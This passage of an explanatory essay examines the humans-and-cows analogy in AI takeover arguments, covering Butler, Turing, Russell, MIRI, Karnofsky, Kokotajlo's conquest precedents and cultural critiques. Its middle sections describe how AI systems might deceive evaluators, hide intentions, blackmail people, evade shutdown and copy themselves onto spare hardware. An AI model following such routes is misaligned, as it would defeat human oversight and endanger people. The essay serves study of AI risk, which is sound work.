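# Power Disparity and Capability Gaps in Arguments about AI Takeover: The Analogy of Humans and Cows, and Its Critics

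## The animal analogy and the difference between capability and power

The animal analogy is an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It compares the position humans might come to have among very capable AI systems with the position other animals now have among humans. The point is that numbers and physical strength alone do not give a species any control over its future. Writers have made the argument with gorillas, ants, chimpanzees, dogs and pigs, and the version with cows is among the simplest.

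The Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's cattle at about 1.5 billion, or one for every five or six people. A grown cow weighs around 600 kilograms, and cows kill some people every year. Yet humans decide nearly everything about a cow's life: which bull sires her calves (often by artificial insemination, so the two never meet), how long each calf stays with her, what she eats and when she dies. Cattle cannot contest any of this, because they cannot learn what the farm is for or agree on a plan with other herds. A single cow can kick or break a fence, but this only takes up an afternoon of the farmer's time and does not change how cattle are farmed. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, was larger and more aggressive but still died out, the last one in Poland in 1627.

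### From Butler's horses to Russell's gorillas

The comparison predates the computer. In June 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler, then running a sheep station in New Zealand, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that people were building their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that man would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler did not think this had to be unpleasant. He wrote that people on the whole treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep kindly, and that the machines would have good reason to do the same because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. The letter is at least half a joke (it ends by calling for war to the death on every machine), but in it Butler distinguishes two questions that people still confuse, who would hold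 power and how the holder would behave. A speaker in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel that grew out of the letter, is not reassured by the prospect of kind treatment. He fears that humans will come to rank beside the machines as the beasts of the field rank beside us, and he complains that many people seem ready to accept this because they expect their keepers to look after them.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, and he cited the novel *Erewhon* to illustrate this. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC broadcast from the same year, Turing (1951) said that being overtaken by machines would humble us much as being overtaken by pigs or rats would. He added that the only reason nobody worries about pigs and rats is that they have lived beside us for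 so long without becoming much cleverer.

Turing was vague about how machines would get so far ahead. Good (1966), a mathematician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though Good added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge quoted Good and added that such a machine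 would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable. A flock of sparrows, worn out by nest-building, decides that a tame owl could help them build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. One sparrow asks whether they should learn how to tame an owl before they bring one home. The others reply that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look. The two or three who stay behind find it difficult to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Bostrom leaves the ending open. Unlike the cow and gorilla analogies, the fable includes a moment of choice, because the sparrows can still decide not to fetch the egg, an option they lose once the owl has grown. In the book's preface, Bostrom also used the example of gorillas,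 whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, as ours would come to depend on a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field).

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave that comparison its usual name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. In a passage that Butterick quotes in *Domination*, Russell supposes that gorillas would disapprove of the result, having "no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, makes a similar point. He says he knows of very few cases in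 which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, and his example is a baby controlling its mother. Mothers have evolved a strong concern for their babies, and the baby's control depends on that concern.

### Where the cow comes in, and what each animal adds

The cow version of the analogy seems to have no single inventor. One place to look for it is the debate of 15 August 2023 between George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They argued over the question that the cow illustrates. Yudkowsky held that AI could be fatal without improving at explosive speed, as long as the capability gap was wide enough. In his main analogy, people are planets, helpful AI systems are moons and dangerous ones are suns, and no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun.

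In a post the day after the debate, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz estimated that all the machines in the world had 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second), against 160,000 for all human brains. At his assumed pace of one doubling every four years, machines would need 16 doublings, or about 64 years, to catch up. Yudkowsky had objected on stage that adding up brains overstates humans' collective ability, because people pool their thinking so badly. Hotz was comparing the total computing power of each side, while Yudkowsky was comparing individual minds.

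Cattle are one of several animals commonly used in this literature, and they appeared in it long before that evening. Butler included them in a list of well-treated animals in 1863. *AGI Analogies*, a 2018 blog essay, reverses the roles, so that the cow stands for the AI and manipulates the humans. Cows got humans to house, feed and protect them by being delicious, a method that no human would think to defend against, and the essay warns that a superior AI might get its way by some equally unfamiliar route.

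Gorillas and cows illustrate different outcomes, though. Few people have ever wished gorillas ill, but hunters, loggers and farmers pursuing their own ends have left both gorilla species critically endangered. Mountain gorillas have increased in recent decades because people decided to protect them, so the gorilla's decline and recovery both depend on what humans want. Cows show what can happen when the stronger party has a use for the weaker one. Humans breed cattle in enormous numbers and have reshaped their bodies for milk and meat, so the species is abundant even though cattle control nothing. Humans could likewise survive without control, and their future could still be bad.

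Stephen Hawking used ants to illustrate harm through indifference. In his example, an engineer on a hydroelectric project floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants. Someone who replies that an AI would have no motive to hurt us therefore addresses the fear of cruelty but not the fear of indifference. Replying that an AI would find us useful does address indifference, but humans find cows useful and still slaughter them.

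### What the terms mean

Much of the disagreement comes from switching between two measures, capability and power. *Capability* is what a system can do at a task when it tries, measured for that system alone. A *capability gap* is the difference in capability between two individual agents or systems, such as one farmer and one cow. *Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance. It depends on capability and also on numbers, resources, coordination and position, such as who holds the keys or sits at the switchboard. A *power disparity* is the difference in power between two parties, each taken as a whole with its allies and resources.

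Suppose a company runs one copy of an AI system and then starts a thousand more. The capability gap between any one copy and a human engineer doesn't change, but if the copies work together, the group becomes much more powerful. If the company then cuts the group off from the internet, each copy can still do the tasks it is given as well as before, but the group loses most of its ability to affect the outside world.

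Butterick, a typographer and lawyer, separates capability from power more sharply than most. He says he fears an entity that could turn him into a domesticated animal, not superior intelligence, which he meets all the time in his work. He expects this entity to be "brutally stupid", something like an advertising network that controls people by feeding them messages. He presents the forecast as a layman's thought experiment. Readers can doubt it and still find it coherent, because the more powerful party does not, by definition, have to be the more intelligent one.

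A disparity might lead to what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one party dominate all others. It might also lead to an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control of the world's future that humans did not grant and cannot take back. A system could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it, and a group of systems could carry out a takeover even if none of them had such an advantage alone.

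Four cases show how far gap and disparity can drift apart. The gap in each is one of individual intelligence.

| Case | Capability gap | Power disparity | What explains the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and cows today | Large | Large | Tools, institutions and coordination, on top of better minds |
| Early humans and large animals | Large | Small | Small bands with simple weapons |
| Spaniards and Incas in the 1530s | Small | Large | Arms, horses, disease and a civil war among the Incas |
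| Two matched states | Small | Small | Similar populations, economies and forces |

"Early" in the second row has to mean well before the late Stone Age, when human hunters may well have helped to wipe out mammoths and other large species. In that earlier period, a person was far cleverer than a lion but still had good reason to fear one. As for the third row, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for AI risk, treats Pizarro's few hundred men as a model for a "cognitively superior" system. But they had no better brains than the people they conquered, and their advantages belong under resources, position and luck.

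The middle rows show that a large capability gap can exist without a large power disparity, and the reverse. Both are large between humans and cows, so the cow example can't show which one accounts for how humans treat cows, or whether the gap produced the disparity.

### The argument in numbered premises

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* tries to lay out the standard case for AI risk and find its holes. The analogy is meant to support one step in that case, which is that AI systems would have easier access to power and resources than humans do because they would be far more intelligent. The full argument from cows is as follows.

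1. Humans decide what happens to cows, and the cows' numbers and strength do not let them prevent it.
2. Humans have this power because an individual human is far more capable than an individual cow.
3. Developers may build AI systems that exceed humans in capability by a comparable margin.
4. A gap of that size would give those systems the same sort of power over any humans who faced them unaided.
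5. Humans would find no allies able to make up the difference, and in particular no help from moderately capable systems (AI systems clearly less capable than the strongest one in existence, but still useful for research, defence or policing).
6. The strongest systems would use their power at humanity's expense, because they would be misaligned, that is, pursuing goals that their developers and users did not intend.

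If all six hold, humans end up where the cows are, and the result is an AI takeover.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is a claim about causes in human history, and it provides most of the plausibility of premise 4. A defender can give up premise 2 and argue from the power disparity alone, but then needs another reason to think that capable machines would acquire that much power. The animal analogy supports premise 6 the least. Humans are only one example of a dominant species, and Butler considered the same livestock and predicted that machines would treat humans kindly. The cases also differ because people are making the AI systems and can try to choose their goals, while cows played no part in making humans. The usual reply is that developers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They run a training process that searches for a network that scores well, and they only partly understand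 the resulting network.

The critics fall into three camps. The first rejects premise 2 and argues that humans rule over animals mainly because of accumulated culture and large-scale cooperation, with individual intelligence playing a minor part. The second accepts that AI systems could become overwhelmingly powerful but questions premise 6, asking why they would use that power against people. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, develops this question in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. He includes a system's attitude to the acts a takeover would require among its incentives, so a firm enough prohibition on those acts could stop a system that would have liked the result. The third camp rejects premise 5. It expects many moderately capable systems, with enough of them on the human side to hold the strongest one in check, so it cares less about whether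 a system pulls ahead of humans than about how far it pulls ahead of other AI systems.

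## The case that a large power disparity is itself the danger

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that anyone who accepts that AI systems could defeat all of humanity in a fight should already be worried, before hearing why the systems would start one. By defeat, Karnofsky means that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which is a much higher bar than manipulation or misinformation. Many arguments about AI takeover begin with what an AI system might want, but Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begins with what it could do. He reasons that very few things could end civilisation if they tried, and he would like to hear why a new one is safe before people build it.

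One explanation for how machines could come to have so much power is a capability gap between them and people, like the gap that gives humans power over cattle in premise 2. Karnofsky instead assumes AI systems about as capable as people and explains the power disparity by their numbers, speed and coordination.

### A capability gap with no ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, has spent two decades on the first answer. Rob Bensinger wrote most of MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reviewed it. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book with the same conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

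The essay's first claim is that nothing special happens at the human level. According to MIRI, Go programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within three days of starting from scratch. Chess supports the claim less well, because programs reached master strength in the early 1980s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. The human range can therefore take years to cross, even if it is not a barrier.

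MIRI expects a wide gap mostly because of differences in hardware. A transistor switches at least ten million times faster than a neuron fires. Developers can sometimes give a system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. Evolution also never selected people for doing science, and people are poor at parts of it, such as mental arithmetic. Given these differences and the feedback loop that Good described, in which AI systems improve AI systems, MIRI thinks AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long.

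MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. In one calendar week, they would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 190 years' worth. MIRI rounds this up to two hundred years of scientific progress and compares the resulting conflict to one between a modern army and an eleventh-century army.

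A year's worth of thought would not produce a year's worth of progress, though, because experiments take time. MIRI acknowledges this, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not make the weekly shop a hundred times quicker, but argues that fast thinkers would run fewer tests. Programmers at Google can try several designs in a day, while engineers who build space probes get few attempts and rely on careful planning and cheap simulation. A mind that found every test slow would approach every project the way those engineers do. It would also prefer to work with very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and multiply much faster than anything on a human scale.

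It is hard to judge how much time this would save, because a simulation is only as good as its measurements, and someone has to take those at the speed of the physical world. But the argument holds even if much of the speed advantage is lost. If physical bottlenecks removed 99 per cent of it, an opponent could still do nearly two years of work in a week, and few governments could keep pace with that for long.

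The essay then argues that the weaker side would not see how it was going to lose. MIRI relies heavily on an analogy with chess here, although it lists over-reliance on analogies among the common errors in this debate. Someone who plays Stockfish, the leading chess program, can be almost certain of losing but have no idea how it will happen, because if she could predict the program's moves, she could play them herself. The real world offers far more options than a chessboard, and MIRI says that people could list a hundred ways for a superintelligence to attack and still have covered very few of them. On this view, a sceptic who finds the flaw in one takeover story has learned very little about the risk, because the story is only a human guess at what a superintelligence would do.

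The chess comparison supports the point about foresight better than it supports the prediction of defeat. Chess players start with equal material, but a newly trained AI system would start with no army, money or legal standing. MIRI replies that the system would avoid an open contest until it had made up the difference. In its account, the system would make itself either indispensable or undetectable and prepare several attempts at once, only one of which would need to work. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in. That estimate also depends on its view that developers will fail to give such a system the right goals.

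### Disparity from numbers

Karnofsky summarises the argument from superintelligence, then says his case doesn't depend on it. He compares AIs to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to fear them, even though the attackers would be no cleverer than us and have no bodies here.

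Karnofsky estimates the size of this population by dividing the computation available by the computation each copy uses. Training a large AI system takes far more computation than running it, so when training ends, the developer has enough hardware to run a great many copies. His inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that one running copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second.

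10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ years of running time

The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 320 million copies for a year. By Karnofsky's count, that is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and somewhere between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also work around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes about 2,000 of them, so 320 million copies could work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time workers. Karnofsky chose inputs that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says the report's central estimates would make the number of copies larger.

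He treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Readers asked whether a developer that had spent all its money on training could afford to run anything afterwards. He answered that a company that could raise the money for a speculative project could surely raise the same amount again once the project had worked.

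Karnofsky thinks switching off the servers would make things harder for the AI systems without stopping them, and in a long appendix he describes how they might get round it. They would need property where humans could not shut them down, which he calls an AI headquarters. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent servers and buy land for them, so that on paper it all belonged to humans. Or they might stay on a company's own machines and fake the signs of ordinary work. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

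Keeping the number of AI systems low would not obviously help. With few systems running, a great deal of computing power would sit idle or do other work, and a single system that broke out could copy itself onto it with little competition. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks."

The copies count as a single party only if they work together, and Karnofsky assumes at the outset that they do. He relies on the same assumption in his short reply to people who expect rival AI systems to balance each other, where he says that what matters is the combined strength of all the AIs compared with that of humans.

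### What the copies would cost

Karnofsky wrote before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gave better answers when it used more computation on each question. Its successor, o3, cost about $3,000 at its strongest setting for a single task in ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. *Scaling inference*, a post from January 2025, applies this to Karnofsky's scenario. It predicts that new frontier models will cost about a thousand times more to deploy than people had assumed. If the first human-level systems are that expensive, no developer could run hundreds of millions of them.

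Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that if each copy needs a hundred times more computation to perform well, the developer can put the new model to work on only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. He adds that the first human-level systems might for a time cost more than the people who could do the same work, which would slow the loop in which AI earnings pay for more AI. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the same two effects.

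Putting these changes into Karnofsky's division shows how sensitive it is.

| Computation for training | Computation to run one copy, per second | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | about 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ (a hundred times more) | about 3.2 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁷ (a thousand times more) | about 320,000 |
| 10²⁷ (a thousand times less) | 10¹⁴ | about 320,000 |

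The bottom row, which does not involve reasoning models, shows that the enormous population depends on human-level AI taking a huge amount of computation to train. If developers reach human-level AI with a thousandth of that computation, the hardware left over from training can run only a thousandth as many copies, even at Karnofsky's low figure for the computation each copy needs. A workforce of 320,000 tireless experts is larger than Google's but far smaller than a twentieth of the world's workers.

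Running costs fall over time, however. *Scaling inference* notes that they were falling about tenfold a year, and on the test that prompted the objection they have since fallen faster than that. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI, has verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, at 52 cents a task. The o3 model scored 88 per cent at about $3,000 a task. This drop probably exaggerates the general trend, because developers had years to get good at these particular puzzles. The price of an old ability is also a poor guide to what a new one costs when it first appears.

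In a reply to the post, Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, gave another reason to expect costs to fall. He thinks the main use of an expensive reasoning model is to produce training data for the next model. The developer keeps the runs that reach a right answer, cuts out the dead ends, and trains a successor to get there directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, went through many rounds of this and became superhuman and cheap to run. If human-level AI follows the same course, high running costs would limit the number of such AIs only for the first months or years after it arrives.

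The thousandfold drop in the number of copies also overstates the drop in what they could do together. A developer with a fixed amount of hardware can run many copies that think briefly or a few that think for a long time, and it would choose the few only if it got more out of them. *Scaling inference* therefore rates large or fast populations of AI systems as less of a concern than before, and a single system of superior quality, which is MIRI's version of the danger, as slightly more of one.

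Even if the copies are affordable, someone still has to find them work. A drug company that hired a million excellent chemists would soon have more candidate drugs than it could test, and would still have to wait for trial patients, regulators and factories. It would also have to decide who reports to whom and how to keep the chemists from duplicating each other's experiments. More capable AI systems could take over some of the managing, and software research divides into parallel tasks more easily than chemistry does. But the difficulty of putting so many workers to use is a good reason to doubt that hundreds of millions of AI workers would make their owner extremely rich within a year.

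It is a weaker reason to doubt the takeover itself. Systems can look for security holes or for people to bribe without trial patients, a regulator's approval, or numbers in the hundreds of millions. They would need a way for a fairly small force to defeat a much larger society.

### Three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued against a view he had heard from other researchers, that a party must be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. He presented three Spanish and Portuguese commanders of the early sixteenth century as precedents for takeover without that advantage.

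| Commander | Own force | Opponents | Other help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 men on landing, about 1,000 Spaniards at the final assault | An empire of several million, with 80,000 to 300,000 warriors at the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 native allies; smallpox | Conquest of the Aztec empire |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | Civil war, an epidemic, some of the Inca generals | Rule through puppet emperors, full control by 1572 |
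| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Richer states around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannon | Local allies, better ships | Control of strategic ports |

Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains these conquests. Steel and gunpowder helped, but armoured men could still die and powder ran short. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it, and sailed home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from experience. The Spaniards had already taken the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The invaders judged well which promises they could break and which rulers would let them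 come close. The people they met had never dealt with such invaders and often misjudged them.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning, despite knowing very little about the place and fighting constantly among themselves. Cortés had to break off his campaign to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. If so, an AI system would not need self-replicating nanobots or irresistible powers of persuasion to take over. Kokotajlo imagines a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are in charge and use obedient humans to suppress the rest.

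If he is right, the conquests show something slightly different from the cow analogy. Humans start with far more power than cattle, whereas Cortés landed with far less than the Aztecs by any ordinary measure. The disparity in his favour came later, as he took a hostage and then gained tens of thousands of allies, so that Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of his forces in the final assault.

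Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, replied that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause. Old World diseases killed a huge share of the population of the Americas, up to 95 per cent by some estimates, while the Spaniards were largely immune. In Peru, smallpox arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that was under way when Pizarro arrived. Africans had immunity to these diseases, and Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Barnett accepted that small groups with small advantages sometimes take over large areas, but denied that the small advantages are enough on their own. If the lesson of the Americas is about disease, he thought, people should worry about AI systems that engineer pandemics rather than look for parallels in Spanish diplomacy.

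Other readers, drawing on historians such as Matthew Restall, stressed the role of allies. They argued that Cortés and Pizarro had helped local enemies bring down two fairly new and widely hated empires. The Spaniards had much more trouble with the Maya, who were already fragmented and had no single ruler to capture, and the Portuguese had little success in China or Japan.

Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the strength of the Aztecs and Incas by 90 per cent, a force that had faced odds of 10,000 to one would still have faced odds of 1,000 to one. Barnett disagreed. He thought a society that loses nine-tenths of its people within a few years is closer to collapse than to a tenth of its former strength, because it also loses its chain of command and its harvests. Kokotajlo then pointed out that the death toll at the time was nearer to half. The Black Death had done comparable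 damage in Europe, and as far as he knew no band of adventurers had taken over a European kingdom afterwards. For a while he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he removed that caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

The timing of the epidemics partly supports both sides. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had entered the capital, taken the emperor hostage and found his most important allies, so disease can't explain how 500 men got that far. But the Aztecs then drove him out of the city with heavy losses, and he took it only after the epidemic, with an enormous native army. In Peru the epidemic came first, which supports Barnett's view. Afonso had no epidemic, but he took only ports and never tried to rule the lands behind them. So in none of the three cases did a tiny force conquer a whole country with a healthy population.

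The Battle of Plassey in 1757 comes closer. The East India Company had sent Robert Clive from Madras with a small army, and that January he retook Calcutta from the ruler of Bengal. He then secretly won over Mir Jafar, who commanded the ruler's army, and much of that army changed sides. The Company later gained the right to collect taxes across Bengal. Clive's success owed little to disease and a great deal to Mir Jafar, who thought he was using the foreigners for his own ends. The conquests therefore seem a fair warning about what a modest advantage can do against a divided society, but they are much weaker evidence that it would be enough against a united one.

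### What to expect beforehand

Both versions of the case depend on a period in which the AI systems are more dangerous than most people realise. MIRI's superintelligence has to acquire resources, and Karnofsky's copies need time to set up somewhere safe. The versions differ on how much humans would notice during this period.

MIRI expects no useful warning from an AI capable of taking over, because such a system could also hide its intentions. It expects warnings to come from weaker systems that are still bad at deception. In *Sleeper Agents*, a paper from January 2024, Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions in training. The model kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned, rather incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI fears that people will see such clumsy attempts and decide that the behaviour is harmless. Developers who train away the visible attempts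 may also be teaching their systems to conceal such thoughts. Recognising the danger would not be enough either, because one company can halt while its competitors carry on.

Karnofsky expects warning signs. In his scenario, people occasionally catch AI systems lying, stealing or exploiting security holes, but the world keeps using AI because it is so profitable. He compares this with the run-up to a civil war, when people who want a revolt mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then turn to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. One reader answered that humans might change just as quickly after a bad enough scare, and would have better reason to unite than the parties to a civil war, since nearly everyone would lose from a takeover. The reader admitted that humanity's record on global problems is patchy.

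Ord thinks that if the first human-level systems are too expensive to run widely, safety researchers could study them and world leaders could see them demonstrated before the systems had changed much. Gwern's argument suggests that they might not get that chance, because a company that can use its best model to train a better one has good reason to keep it internal, and outsiders may never learn that it exists.

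If Karnofsky is right, incidents should continue, and probably become more frequent as people use more AI systems. If MIRI is right, they should become rarer once the systems are good enough to avoid being caught. Successful safety training would produce the same decline, so developers would have to look inside the systems to find out why it had happened. MIRI says nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

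## The objection that human dominance did not come from individual intelligence

People began domesticating the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, about 10,000 years ago. Nearly everything that gives a farmer power over his herd today, including the knowledge of how to breed, fence and vaccinate cattle, came to him from other people, most of them long dead. Several critics of the animal analogy start from this fact. They argue that Premise 2 is wrong to attribute human power over cows to the greater capability of each individual human, because that power came from culture. If they are right, a machine more intelligent than we are would not, for that reason alone, have the power over us that we have over cattle.

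### A step that can happen only once

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes the argument with chimpanzees in place of cows. He accepts that humans, whose brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzees', do better at a wide range of mental tasks, although chimpanzees beat them at some working memory tests and certain maze games. He puts more weight on humans' ability to learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate closely within their groups.

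Symbolic language lets people form a concept such as natural selection, write it down and improve on it. An educated person can learn how planets move or how life developed, which no chimpanzee can do. Humans also accumulate technology. Chimpanzees use sticks and stones, but only humans build on their ancestors' inventions, which is how humans went from using no energy beyond their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year.

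Vinding calls each of these a change from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. Physicists can predict orbits a little more accurately, but they can't invent physics again. Larger libraries and power stations also extend what people already have. AI systems might therefore be far ahead of humans in degree, but the gap would not be like the one between humans and chimpanzees. He also points out that most of the change happened between early and modern humans, as people exchanged ideas and built on each other's work. He infers that a better "brain" inside one machine is unlikely to produce a sudden leap in power, but adds that this is no reason to be complacent about AI.

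Vinding extends his argument to understanding. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can reason about many kinds of minds, including more capable ones. The writer Ramez Naam says that people can also reason about a computer built around a whole star, because they can already calculate how much it could compute and how long its signals would take to reach the next one.

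This is a fair answer to the claim that a superintelligence would be beyond all comprehension, but it has less bearing on who would win a conflict. A chess grandmaster who knows the rules, the openings and roughly how Stockfish works still loses to it.

Human history also gives a reason to doubt that differences of degree are much safer. The Spaniards and the Incas both had language, cumulative technology and an organised state, so in these respects they differed only in degree, yet the Spaniards conquered the Incas. The conquest fits Vinding's account of where power comes from, but it counts against the reassurance he draws from that account.

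Humans may also still lack some important abilities entirely. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggest that one is the ability to copy a mind. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and much of the expert's skill dies with her. An AI system could copy itself, with everything it had learned, in seconds or minutes. The post's author replies that passing on knowledge much better than humans do may matter far less than being able to do it at all. Similar reasoning could apply to faster thinking, which only adds to something humans already do. It is less convincing about copying, which would transfer skills directly, whereas people have to teach one another through language.

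### How wide the human range is

Vinding also disputes a popular picture in which the village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side on a long scale of intelligence, with AI far above both. He uses the example of chess, where Elo ratings predict players' results against each other. A beginner starts at around 300, nearly 2,600 points below the highest rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates put perfect play at about 3600, only about 700 points above Carlsen. Computers needed more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

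The estimate of perfect play looks shaky, because the best programs now have ratings above 3600 on lists that rank them against each other, though those ratings are not directly comparable with human ones. But even if Vinding's figures are right, the shorter distance is enough to settle a match. The Elo formula gives the share of the points that Carlsen could expect against a perfect player:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(718 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.016

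He would score fewer than two points in a hundred games, counting each draw as half a point. So a wide range of human ability might delay AI systems, but it would not protect people from a system slightly above the top of that range.

### One dominant species and its late start

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues mainly that the analogy has a sample size of one. If greater intelligence reliably brought control, it ought to do so among other animals. Yet the lions and leopards that live alongside chimpanzees, though presumably less intelligent, kill them fairly often. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, similarly notes that elephants do not rule gnats. The post concludes that some qualitative divide separates humans from other animals, and that whether another lies between us and future AI is an open question. Its author has seen no reason to be 90 per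 cent confident that one does.

This is a good objection to inferring a power disparity directly from a capability gap. But it is not very reassuring, because the idea that capability brings power only past a threshold also rests on the single case of human dominance, and nobody knows where the next threshold would be.

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, raises this objection in *Better without AI*, his book on the technology's risks. He writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. In his account, technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not happen because people had become innately cleverer. *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old and farming around 12,000, so the species went without farming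 for about 96 per cent of its existence.

Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. Long before anyone farmed, people were cooking their food and had spread from Africa to Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But the dates are still a serious problem for premise 2, because if human power grew enormously while human brains hardly changed, the brains can't explain the growth.

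Individual abilities may still explain why humans were the species that became dominant. Chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and built nothing comparable, and being raised among humans does not close the gap. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising an infant chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. Gua was ahead of Donald at many practical tasks, but in nine months she never learned to speak, and he began to copy her food calls. Culture can explain the difference between a modern person and a Stone Age one, but explaining why a chimpanzee can't absorb that culture requires looking at individual abilities.

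### The evidence from explorers, cooks and children

Much of the evidence for the cultural explanation comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whose book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes what happens to capable people without access to the right culture. One case is Robert Burke's expedition across Australia, which began in 1860. In 1861 Burke and two companions ran short of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived on fish and nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground into flour. The explorers made nardoo flour too, but apparently without the full local method, which counteracts an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate a lot of it and grew weaker. Burke and William Wills died, while John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

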